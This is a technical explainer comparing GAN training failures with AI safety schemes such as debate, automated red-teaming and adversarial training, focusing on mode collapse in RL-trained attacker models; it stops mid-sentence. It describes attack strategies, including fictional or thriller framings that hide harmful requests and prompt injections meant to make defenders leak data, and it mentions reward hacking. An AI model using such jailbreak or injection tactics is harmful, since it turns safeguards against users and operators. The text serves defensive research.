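# GAN training failures and adversarial alignment schemes: mode collapse, oscillation, imbalance and the regularized critic

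## How a GAN is trained, and which parts of the alignment schemes resemble it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. The generator produces artificial samples, most often images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial samples and scores each one as real or generated. It is trained to tell the two apart, while the generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator scores as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the method and proved that, under ideal conditions, the competition ends with a generator that reproduces the real data exactly. Those conditions rarely hold in practice, and GANs became known for several characteristic training failures.

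AI safety researchers have since proposed several schemes that also train language models by setting one model against another. In debate, two models argue before a judge. In automated red-teaming, one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave. In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that an attack has made as difficult as possible. Whether GAN failures are a warning for these schemes depends on how similar the procedures are, and they are less similar than the shared word "adversarial" suggests.

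### The GAN loop

Training starts with a noise vector $z$, a list of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$. The generator $G$ turns $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, such as a grid of pixel values. Different draws of $z$ should give different samples, since in the basic design the noise is the generator's only source of variety. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$, real or generated, and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data.

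A single formula, the minimax loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, defines the contest:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over real samples in the first term and generated samples in the second. Both terms are negative, and both approach zero as the discriminator improves. A discriminator that outputs 0.9 on every real sample and 0.1 on every generated one gives $V = 2\log 0.9 \approx -0.21$. One that outputs 0.5 on everything gives $V = 2\log 0.5 \approx -1.39$. The discriminator's updates push $V$ up and the generator's push it down, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The generator can affect only the second term, because the first does not contain $G$.

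In each round of training, the algorithm draws a small batch of noise vectors and an equal number of real samples, then moves the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises $V$. It may repeat this step $k$ times. Then it draws fresh noise and moves the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers $V$. To find that direction, it works backwards through the discriminator, whose weights stay fixed during this step, and calculates for every pixel of a generated image whether a slightly higher or lower value would have raised the discriminator's score.

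Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, the choice that needs the least computation. Training the discriminator to perfection in every round would have taken too much computation and, on a finite dataset, led to overfitting. In a later survey of the field, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) preferred to update both networks simultaneously, one step each. Google's developer page *GAN Training* describes longer turns, in which one network trains for one or more passes through the data while the other is held constant, so that the generator does not have to train against a discriminator that keeps changing.

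The ideal end point follows from a short calculation. Hold the generator fixed and write $p_g$ for the distribution of its samples. At any particular $x$, the discriminator's output contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$. An expression of the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is largest at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

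If some kind of picture is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator, $D^*$, gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. With $D^*$ in the loss, the generator minimizes $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$, where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the data exactly. At that point $D^*(x) = 1/2$ everywhere, so the discriminator can only guess, and the two players are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing alone.

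The accompanying proof that training reaches this point needs two assumptions that real training does not satisfy. The discriminator must become optimal in every round, and the updates must act on the distribution $p_g$ itself rather than on the weights of a network that represents it. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that with neural networks, the loss is no longer convex in the generator's weights or concave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence guarantees no longer apply. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves a weaker guarantee. If the two networks have separate learning rates, then under further assumptions training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither network can lower its own loss by a small change to its own weights. Training may not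 stay at equilibrium, because a discriminator that can only guess gives random feedback, and a generator that keeps learning from it can get worse. Google therefore describes convergence as "often a fleeting, rather than stable, state".

In practice, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples early in training, and the term $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ then gives the generator very little gradient to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. This change keeps the same fixed point, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

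Four failures recur in the GAN literature:

- Mode collapse: the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample it should cover, such as the same dog from several angles.
- Oscillation: the two networks keep changing in response to each other without settling or making lasting progress.
- Imbalance: one network, usually the discriminator, becomes so much stronger that the other stops receiving a useful signal.
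- The uninformative discriminator: without regularization, meaning added noise or penalties that restrain it, the discriminator gives scores that do not help the generator improve.

None of them has a complete cure, by Google's account.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Goodfellow described the generator as learning by "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". Debate and most red-teaming loops use ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained is called the policy. The policy assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. A language model does this for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces an answer by choosing one token after another. A scorer gives each output a number, called the reward. Training samples outputs from the policy, collects their rewards, and adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable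 and those with low rewards less probable. The scorer can be a person, another model or a few lines of code, because the procedure uses only the score. If the scorer makes errors, the policy may raise its reward by exploiting them instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

A common safeguard is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics, gives the standard form, in which the reward for token $o_t$ in an answer to question $q$ is

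$$r_t = r_\varphi(q,o_{\le t}) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

Here $r_\varphi$ is the scorer's reward, $\pi_\theta$ the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 where the reference gave it 0.2, the penalty for choosing that token is $\beta\log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further away.

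The same paper introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the policy can learn from the difference between expectation and result. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and gives each output an advantage relative to its group:

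$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf r)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf r)}$$

Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two get an advantage of +1 and become more probable, while the last two get −1. The KL penalty is part of the loss, not the reward. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group, which is why GRPO usually runs with many samples per prompt. For the same reason, the policy learns nothing from the rewards when every output in a group earns the same one, whether all of them succeeded or all of them failed.

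### Debate, red-teaming and adversarial training as procedures

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training game for very capable systems, whose answers people may be unable to judge directly. Two agents receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to maximize its probability of winning. The agents learn by self-play, against either the same model or another model learning alongside it. Because human time is scarce, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate. In the original proposal, debate is primarily a way of producing a reward, although people often take it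 to mean a conversation between finished models.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point at which one side runs out of replies, rather than compare every destination in the world. This depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical question. They also hoped that training would be stable near equilibrium. They described an alternative in which agents learn honesty, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then start losing to them, which resembles a familiar problem in GAN training.

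Current experiments tend to use unequal roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a proposer wrote a solution to a mathematics problem and a debate critic argued that it was wrong. (The paper calls the proposer the "generator", but this is unrelated to a GAN's generator.) A weaker language model with fixed weights judged each exchange by casting eight independent votes. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. A single model played both roles under different instructions, and every training batch included examples of both. The correct answers were used to measure progress but not to calculate the reward, because a task with known answers doesn't need a judge.

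Red-teaming means provoking a system's failures to find them before users do. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated it in three steps. An attacker model writes a test input, the target model replies, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) estimates how likely the reply is to be harmful. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to write inputs that raise that estimate. In this version, only the attacker learns, while the classifier and the target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, stay fixed.

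The setup becomes a contest between learners when the target also learns, as a defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) co-trains the two models in the same run. The attacker learns for a number of steps while the defender stays frozen, and then they swap. A third model, GPT-4.1, scores how far the defender's reply fulfils a harmful request, with a score $\mathcal A$ between 0 and 1. The attacker's reward includes $\mathcal A$, and the defender's reward on the same request is $1-\mathcal A$. With this reward alone, a defender could score perfectly by refusing every request, so part of each defender batch consists of harmless requests, for which the reward is helpfulness.

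*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a related system, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The two roles receive opposing rewards based on how harmful the reply is, and smaller rewards enforce an output format and keep the attacker's rewritten request faithful to the original.

Adversarial training is older than either of these and comes from image classification, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a problem inside a problem:

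$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part, the attack, takes a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and searches a set $\mathcal S$ of permitted small changes for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the model's loss $L$. The outer part, the repair, adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered picture. This basic form has no second network. The attack is a search that starts afresh for each example.

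With text, the inner search takes a lot of computation because it has to try out combinations of words. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) moved the search into the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. Because these numbers, unlike words, can change by small amounts, the search needed orders of magnitude less computation. A second loss on ordinary data preserves the model's usefulness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same two-part objective, with one loss for harmless responses under attack and another for utility.

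| Procedure | Who produces | Who opposes | What sets the reward | What is frozen | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Generator | Discriminator | The discriminator's score; the discriminator itself learns from samples labelled real or generated | Nothing permanently; in alternating schedules each network waits its turn | Yes with the minimax loss, no with the common substitute |
| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Proposer | Debate critic | Votes of a weaker judge model | The judge | In effect yes: the judge's rewards sum to 1, though penalties for format and length come on top |
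| Red-teaming, fixed target (Perez and colleagues) | Attacker | A target that does not learn | A classifier's estimate of harm | Target and classifier | No, since there is only one learner |
| Red-teaming, co-trained (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Attacker | Defender | A judge model's scores | The judge permanently, attacker and defender in turn | Only in the score for harmful replies |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues; Xhonneux for text) | The inner search | The model under repair | A loss computed against a known correct or desired response | The model's weights, during the search | Yes for the attack loss, no once a utility loss is added |

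### Where the resemblance ends

A GAN has two parties, while debate and red-teaming have three. A GAN's discriminator both opposes the generator and scores it, whereas in the alignment schemes the debate critic or the defender opposes and a separate judge scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their attacker and defender to a generator and discriminator. The comparison is fair in that the two have rewards of opposite sign, but their defender only answers requests, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. A warning about discriminators can therefore apply to either the opponent or the judge. The difference matters because some advice, such as how to keep a discriminator informative, concerns a scorer that keeps learning, and in these schemes the scorer usually does not. One exception is a variant of GRPO in which *DeepSeekMath* periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs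 mixed with 10 percent older data, which makes the scorer much more like a discriminator.

The scorers also differ in what keeps them accurate. A GAN's discriminator has real data as a fixed reference, and every sample in its training batch is correctly labeled real or generated because its source is known. If the generator finds a trick that fools the discriminator, samples containing the trick appear in the next batch labeled "generated", and the discriminator can learn to reject them. A frozen judge can't learn from its mistakes, so a trick that works on it early in training will work just as well later unless an opponent exposes it. In debate, the critic is itself rewarded for persuading the same fallible judge. Adversarial training is closer to the GAN in this respect because its loss refers to a known label or desired response.

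The reference data also define success for a GAN, whose generator is optimal when it matches the whole distribution of real samples, including its variety. A reward for successful attacks does not by itself require the attacks to differ from one another.

A GAN's generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score as well as from the score itself. This works because an image can change gradually, for example by making a pixel one percent brighter. Words don't allow such small changes, since no word is one percent away from "passport". Goodfellow noted that standard GANs could not produce text for this reason, and listed three ways around the problem: reinforcement learning, smooth approximations to the choice of a word, and working with continuous values such as word embeddings. Debate and the red-teaming loops above use reinforcement learning, and the embedding attacks of adversarial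 training resemble the third approach. Perez and colleagues explicitly avoided assuming that their classifier or target had usable gradients, so that their method would work with any classifier or target.

The drawback is that a debater may receive only one number for an entire argument, whereas a generator receives a direction of improvement for every pixel. Vanishing gradients, a GAN failure, cannot occur in the same form when no gradient passes from scorer to producer. The closest equivalent under GRPO is a group of outputs that all earn the same reward.

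GANs and the alignment schemes also start from different points. A GAN's generator begins with random output and learns about the data only through the discriminator, whereas language models enter these schemes already fluent from pretraining on large amounts of text. Perez and colleagues began with a pretrained attacker, fine-tuned it on test inputs that had already worked, and only then applied reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to keep it near that starting point. The attacker's output is therefore varied from the start and training can reduce that variety, whereas a GAN has to learn to produce it. The attacker and defender may still start unevenly matched. A model trained to be safe tends to avoid writing attacks, so Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone for a while before the defender begins to learn, to keep the defender from dominating.

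Finally, the procedures differ in how much changes during training. A GAN's generator faces a changing reward because the discriminator keeps learning. An attacker trained against a fixed target and a fixed classifier has a stationary problem, so there is no second learner to undo its progress. With co-training, the opponent changes too, as in a GAN. In self-play with a single model, unlike in a standard GAN, each update made for one role also changes the other. The convergence proof of Heusel and colleagues relies on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up. A single network that plays both roles has no separate generator to slow down, although one could presumably give one role's examples less weight than the other's.

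## Mode collapse: attackers that keep repeating one kind of attack

The convergence proof for GANs assumes that the discriminator becomes optimal again after every generator update. Mode collapse results from the updates the generator makes while the discriminator is held fixed.

### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose the discriminator $D$ stops learning. The generator's objective is an average over noise vectors, and each term in that average depends on a single sample, so the best output for one noise vector has nothing to do with the outputs for the others. It is the same every time: the picture $x^*$ with the highest score. With the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in practice,

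$$\max_G\ \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))] = \log \max_x D(x)$$

and a generator reaches this maximum by setting $G(z) = x^*$ for every $z$. The minimax loss gives the same answer. The exception is a tie. If several pictures share the top score, any mixture of them does equally well, and at the ideal equilibrium every picture is tied at 1/2. Even there, the loss only tolerates variety and does nothing to encourage it.

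If a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a generator produces 60% cats and 40% dogs, the best discriminator gives cats a score of $0.5/(0.5+0.6) \approx 0.45$ and dogs $0.5/(0.5+0.4) \approx 0.56$. The generator would need to make only slightly more dogs to match the data, but its best response to this discriminator is to make only dogs. Once the discriminator adapts, dogs score 0.33 and cats score 1, so the generator's best response is to make only cats. The generator can therefore produce every kind of picture over the course of training and still be collapsed at each moment.

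Goodfellow's tutorial attributes mode collapse to the order in which the two networks are optimized. In $\min_G \max_D$, the generator is set first, so its output has to hold up against the discriminator's response. In $\max_D \min_G$, the generator is set last, against a fixed discriminator, and gains nothing by varying its output. Real training alternates small steps between the two networks, which does not clearly favour either order.

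### How GAN training discourages repetition

Minibatch discrimination, which Tim Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives the discriminator a measure of how close each sample is to the others in its batch. The discriminator computes a list of features for each sample, measures the distances between these lists, and converts each distance into a similarity, near 1 for near-copies and near 0 for unrelated samples. It then feeds the sum of each sample's similarities into its final layers along with the sample's ordinary features. This lets the discriminator easily reject a batch of identical dog images, even if each image is flawless. The generator's gradient also passes through the similarities, which pushes each sample away from its neighbours.

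Unrolled GANs, which Luke Metz and colleagues proposed in the same year, restore the order in which the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. Before each generator update, the algorithm simulates $K$ further updates of the discriminator and calculates the generator's gradient through all of them. With $K = 0$ this is an ordinary GAN, and as $K$ grows the generator trains against a discriminator that has responded more fully. In the example, a discriminator that had responded to a switch to dogs alone would score dogs at 0.33, so the generator would no longer gain by switching. The computation required grows with $K$.

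PacGAN, by Zinan Lin and colleagues (2017), has the discriminator classify packs of several samples, each pack either all real or all generated. Packing helps the discriminator detect missing kinds of picture more than it helps with rare ones. For example, suppose real pictures come in ten equally common kinds. One flawed generator omits two kinds and makes the other eight equally often. Another makes all ten, but five have a share of 6% each and five have 14% each. On single pictures, the best possible discriminator is right 60% of the time against either generator. On pairs, it is right 68% of the time against the generator with the missing kinds and only 62% against the other, so the collapsed generator now has more to gain by changing.

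Minibatch discrimination and packing both need a scorer that evaluates several outputs together, but the judges in red-teaming loops usually score one reply at a time. Unrolling needs a gradient that passes through the opponent's learning, which reinforcement learning on text does not provide. None of the three can be used in a language-model run without modification, although the reward for differing from other attacks, described below, builds on the idea behind the first two.

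### The same pull in a language model, and the penalty against it

An attacker model trained against a fixed defender and a fixed judge is in the generator's position. Its expected reward is an average over attacks, and the average is highest when every attack uses the strategy that succeeds most often. What usually holds it back is the KL penalty. For a policy $\pi$ that chooses among strategies $a$ with average reward $r(a)$, the objective is

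$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting the derivative for each $\pi(a)$ to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, makes $\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ equal to $r(a)/\beta$ plus a constant. The optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

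Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. The optimal policy uses the better strategy $\exp(0.1/\beta)$ times as often as the weaker one. At $\beta = 0.1$ this ratio is $e^1 \approx 2.7$, so the better strategy makes up 73% of the attacks. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the share rises to 99.995%. Being more common in the reference model helps the weaker strategy survive only when the penalty is strong. If the reference model used it nine times as often as the better one, it would make up 77% of the attacks at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.04% at $\beta = 0.01$.

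*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training models that grade reasoning step by step, derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse, because every action the reference model might take keeps a probability above zero. This is true but matters little in practice. At $\beta = 0.01$, the second strategy keeps a probability of about one in 22,000, so a run that samples some 1,500 attacks per iteration would see it about once every fourteen iterations, far too rarely to learn from it.

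### Attackers that face one defender

Perez and colleagues found this trade-off in 2022 when they trained attackers against a frozen chatbot with KL penalties of different strengths. Weaker penalties produced questions that drew offensive replies more often but were also more alike.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* compares an attacker trained alone with one from Self-RedTeam, where a single model learns both to attack and to defend. The researchers sampled about 250 attacks from late in each training run, using the same set of starting requests, and GPT-4o assigned each attack to one of 35 known tactics. The attacker trained alone wrapped the request in a detailed narrative in 214 of 248 attacks (86.3%), while the most common tactic in self-play accounted for 29.8%. The effective number of tactics, meaning the number that would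 give the same spread if all were used equally, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play.

The attacker trained alone kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the starting requests had nothing to do with them. Its task was to rewrite each request without changing the intent, so it had partly stopped doing its task. Attacks from self-play were slightly more varied than those of the untrained model.

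One result in the same paper suggests that a learning defender is not enough to prevent collapse. Both roles in Self-RedTeam reason privately before they write. When the researchers removed this hidden reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all the versions they compared, although the defender was still learning.

Other co-trained attackers have also lost variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that theirs tended to settle on a narrow set of framings, presenting the harmful request as research for a thriller or a crime novel. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the effect with different models and several safeguards against unstable updates. Each of the three runs alternated two attacker updates with one defender update, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. Tava used embeddings to represent the meaning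 of each whole attack, and measured diversity as the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker.

After 24 attacker updates, the three attackers retained 61% to 63% of their initial diversity, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical and fictional framings grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Diversity did not fall steadily, and in two of the runs it first rose well above its starting level. The attacks also became longer, which explains part of the decline, since longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding space. Among attacks of similar length, the attackers retained 68% to 72% of their initial diversity.

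### Whether the opponent has anything to do with it

The two-strategy example collapses even though it contains no opponent that learns. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". If that is right, any policy rewarded only for success would narrow, with or without an adversary, so it is a mistake to call this a GAN failure.

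Tava (2026) tested the objection fairly directly in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using three attackers that started from the same model. One trained alongside a learning defender, one against a frozen defender, and one alongside a learning defender but at half the learning rate.

| Share of initial diversity retained | After 12 iterations | After 24 iterations |
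|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Learning defender, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The learning defender seems to have protected diversity halfway through training, but its advantage had almost disappeared by the end. Tava estimates that defender updates delayed the loss of diversity by about six iterations. The slower attacker kept more diversity, but it was also less successful at the same point in training, so some of that diversity may only mean that it had learned less.

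Each condition had only one run, and chance variation was large early on. The first two attackers had identical settings until the defender's first update, after iteration 2, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 by then. Still, the delay is probably real, because the three earlier co-training runs had retained between 0.70 and 0.76 at iteration 12, so the frozen-defender run was well below all four runs with a learning defender. But the two conditions end up in the same place, which matters more for the objection and supports it.

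In these runs, the narrowing seems to begin with the successful attacks. From the first iteration, the successful attacks on a given request lay closer together than the full set of attacks on it, so each GRPO update shifts the attacker toward the narrower group. The next round then rewards it for staying there. In iterations 2 to 12, an attack whose nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. This held equally for learning and frozen defenders, and it held even immediately after a defender update, when one would expect an old attack to stop working.

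Late in the run with the learning defender, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, nearly the same gap as in the two-strategy example, and the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005. The formula can't give the exact shares here, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and training may not have reached its end point. But a weak penalty and a ten-point gap are enough to make one pattern dominant, even though the other attacks still succeeded about half the time. Tava did not measure whether the updates raised the probability of particular attacks, so the records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

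The objection is therefore largely right about the cause, but it leaves out how an opponent can change the rewards. A GAN's discriminator normally counteracts collapse because it learns to lower the score of whatever the generator overproduces. A defender has this effect only if it learns to resist the attack that the attacker overuses. Tava's defender never learned much resistance. Each update took about twelve small optimization steps, and 57% to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded in the last four iterations. In Self-RedTeam, the defender steadily improved and attack success declined. This may be why its attacks stayed varied, although the two systems also differ in their models, rewards and use of hidden reasoning, and Self-RedTeam did badly without that reasoning.

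Even a defender that learns well can leave the attacker relying on a single strategy, only a different one, just as the generator moved from dogs to cats. Suppose that in the example the defender cuts the first strategy's success rate from 60% to 40%. The second strategy, at 50%, is now better by ten percentage points, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the optimal attacker uses it 99.995% of the time.

### Many defenders

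The largest experiment of this kind changed the number of opponents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which is text meant to make an AI system follow instructions it should not trust. The text may be in a web page, an email or a file that the system reads while working for someone else.

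Each round of training begins with a task, a defender chosen from a collection of models, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. The attacker may alter only one designated part of what the defender reads. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the responses before submitting a final version. Automatic checks then give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task from the point where the attacker's text appears. Reinforcement learning updates both models, rewarding the attacker for reaching its goal and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

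In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was also learning. Wallace and colleagues report that training against many defenders reduced the problem, especially when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack. They also report that attackers trained alone were more prone to collapse, as in Self-RedTeam, but they do not show the data for that comparison.

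To test whether the attacker had learned to tell its opponents apart, researchers trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had succeeded against each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer well. The attacker had found weaknesses particular to individual models instead of relying on one attack that worked on all of them.

The best-reply argument explains why this can work, and also why the drafts probably matter. Suppose there are two defenders, A and B, and three attack strategies. The first strategy succeeds 90% of the time against A and 10% against B, the second succeeds 20% against A and 80% against B, and the third succeeds 60% against either. An attacker that cannot tell which defender it faces does best with the third strategy, because the other two average 50%. If it can find out by sending a test message, it does better to use the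 first strategy against A and the second against B, which averages 85%. So a population of defenders produces variety only when the defenders have different weaknesses and the attacker can discover which one it is facing. If the attacker cannot discover this, the population just rewards a different single attack.

The defenders in the nine-model test were frozen, so this source of variety depends on there being several best replies instead of one, not on the opponent's learning. This also limits the test, because an attacker with nine specialized attacks, one per defender, would pass it and could still repeat itself against each defender. Wallace and colleagues did see considerable variety between attempts at the same task, but they judged this by reading the attacks and give no measure of diversity for comparing one defender with many.

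### Paying for variety

One possible remedy is to make the attacker's choices more random. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that act on token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The first adds an entropy bonus when entropy drops too low, but only for the first five tokens of an attack, which set its strategy. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, estimates whether learning from each token would raise or lower entropy, then rescales the contributions of the two groups so that their effects cancel. They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks for each test request.

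| Result | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Successful attacks | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance between embeddings (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that most of the variety was superficial. The attacker might claim to be making a documentary or running a training course instead of writing another thriller, but it still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional project. The bonus was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. Entropy-flow optimization was stable but barely increased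 variety, because there was little imbalance for it to correct.

An attacker can spread its probability over the many ways to word a request for help with a thriller without ever trying another strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to reflect differences between strategies. They suggest, but did not test, an additional reward for attacks that are new compared with earlier ones or with others in the same GRPO group.

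Such a reward would bring the principle of minibatch discrimination into red-teaming, because an attack's value would depend on what the attacker does elsewhere. Return to the strategies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, drop the KL penalty, and subtract from each attack's reward a constant $c$ times the share $p$ of attacks that already use its strategy. The attacker has no reason to shift in either direction when

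$$0.6 - c\,p = 0.5 - c\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 1/2 + 0.05/c$ for the better strategy. With $c = 0.2$ the split is 75:25, and with $c = 1$ it is 55:45. If $c$ is 0.1 or less, the better strategy takes everything. A KL penalty holds the attacker near whatever mixture it started with, good or bad. A penalty on repetition makes the mixture itself profitable, including strategies that the attacker has only just discovered.

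*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related method, inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. A common success then gets a smaller reward than a rare one, and the policy settles where probabilities are proportional to the original rewards. In the example, this again means about 55:45. A KL penalty can still be added, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

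Several red-teaming methods already reward variety, but they differ in what they compare an attack with. In the method of Alex Beutel and colleagues (2024), a language model first generates a varied list of goals. The attacker then makes a series of attempts at each goal, with one reward for success and another for differing from its previous attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the resulting attacks as both effective and diverse. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, also from 2024, adds a reward for attacks that differ from those the attacker has produced so far. Rainbow Teaming, from the same year, does not train the attacker. It keeps a grid of attacks sorted by topic and style, and a new attack competes only with the one already in its cell, so a very successful attack in one style cannot displace an attack in another.

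All of these need a measure of difference, and an attacker will exploit a poor one. In Tava's records of the follow-up experiment, the distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request fell by as much as half, but their overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed, so a reward for new wording would have stayed close to its maximum throughout the collapse. Embedding distance is a better measure, but short attacks score higher on it than long ones even before training, so an attacker might earn part of the reward by writing short attacks.

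Labels for whole strategies, like the 35 tactics in the Self-RedTeam comparison, look closer to what Bullwinkel and colleagues have in mind, but they can also mislead. In one of Tava's earlier co-training runs, the mix of labelled strategies became more even from the first update to the last. A reward based on labels would have scored this as progress, but over the same period attacks that shared a label and a request became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

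## Oscillation: when two models keep undoing each other's progress

A generator that makes only dogs, then only cats, then only dogs again has collapsed at every moment and oscillates over time. In the earlier example, the generator jumped straight to its best reply whenever the discriminator changed. Real training moves both networks in small steps, but even then they often fail to settle between the extremes. A GAN with two parameters is enough to show why.

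### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built the example and named it the Dirac-GAN. The real data consist of a single number, 0. The generator always outputs the number $\theta$, so it reproduces the data when $\theta = 0$. The discriminator multiplies its input $x$ by a slope $\psi$ and gives the score $\psi x$. A high score here means "generated", the reverse of the $D(x)$ used so far. The loss is

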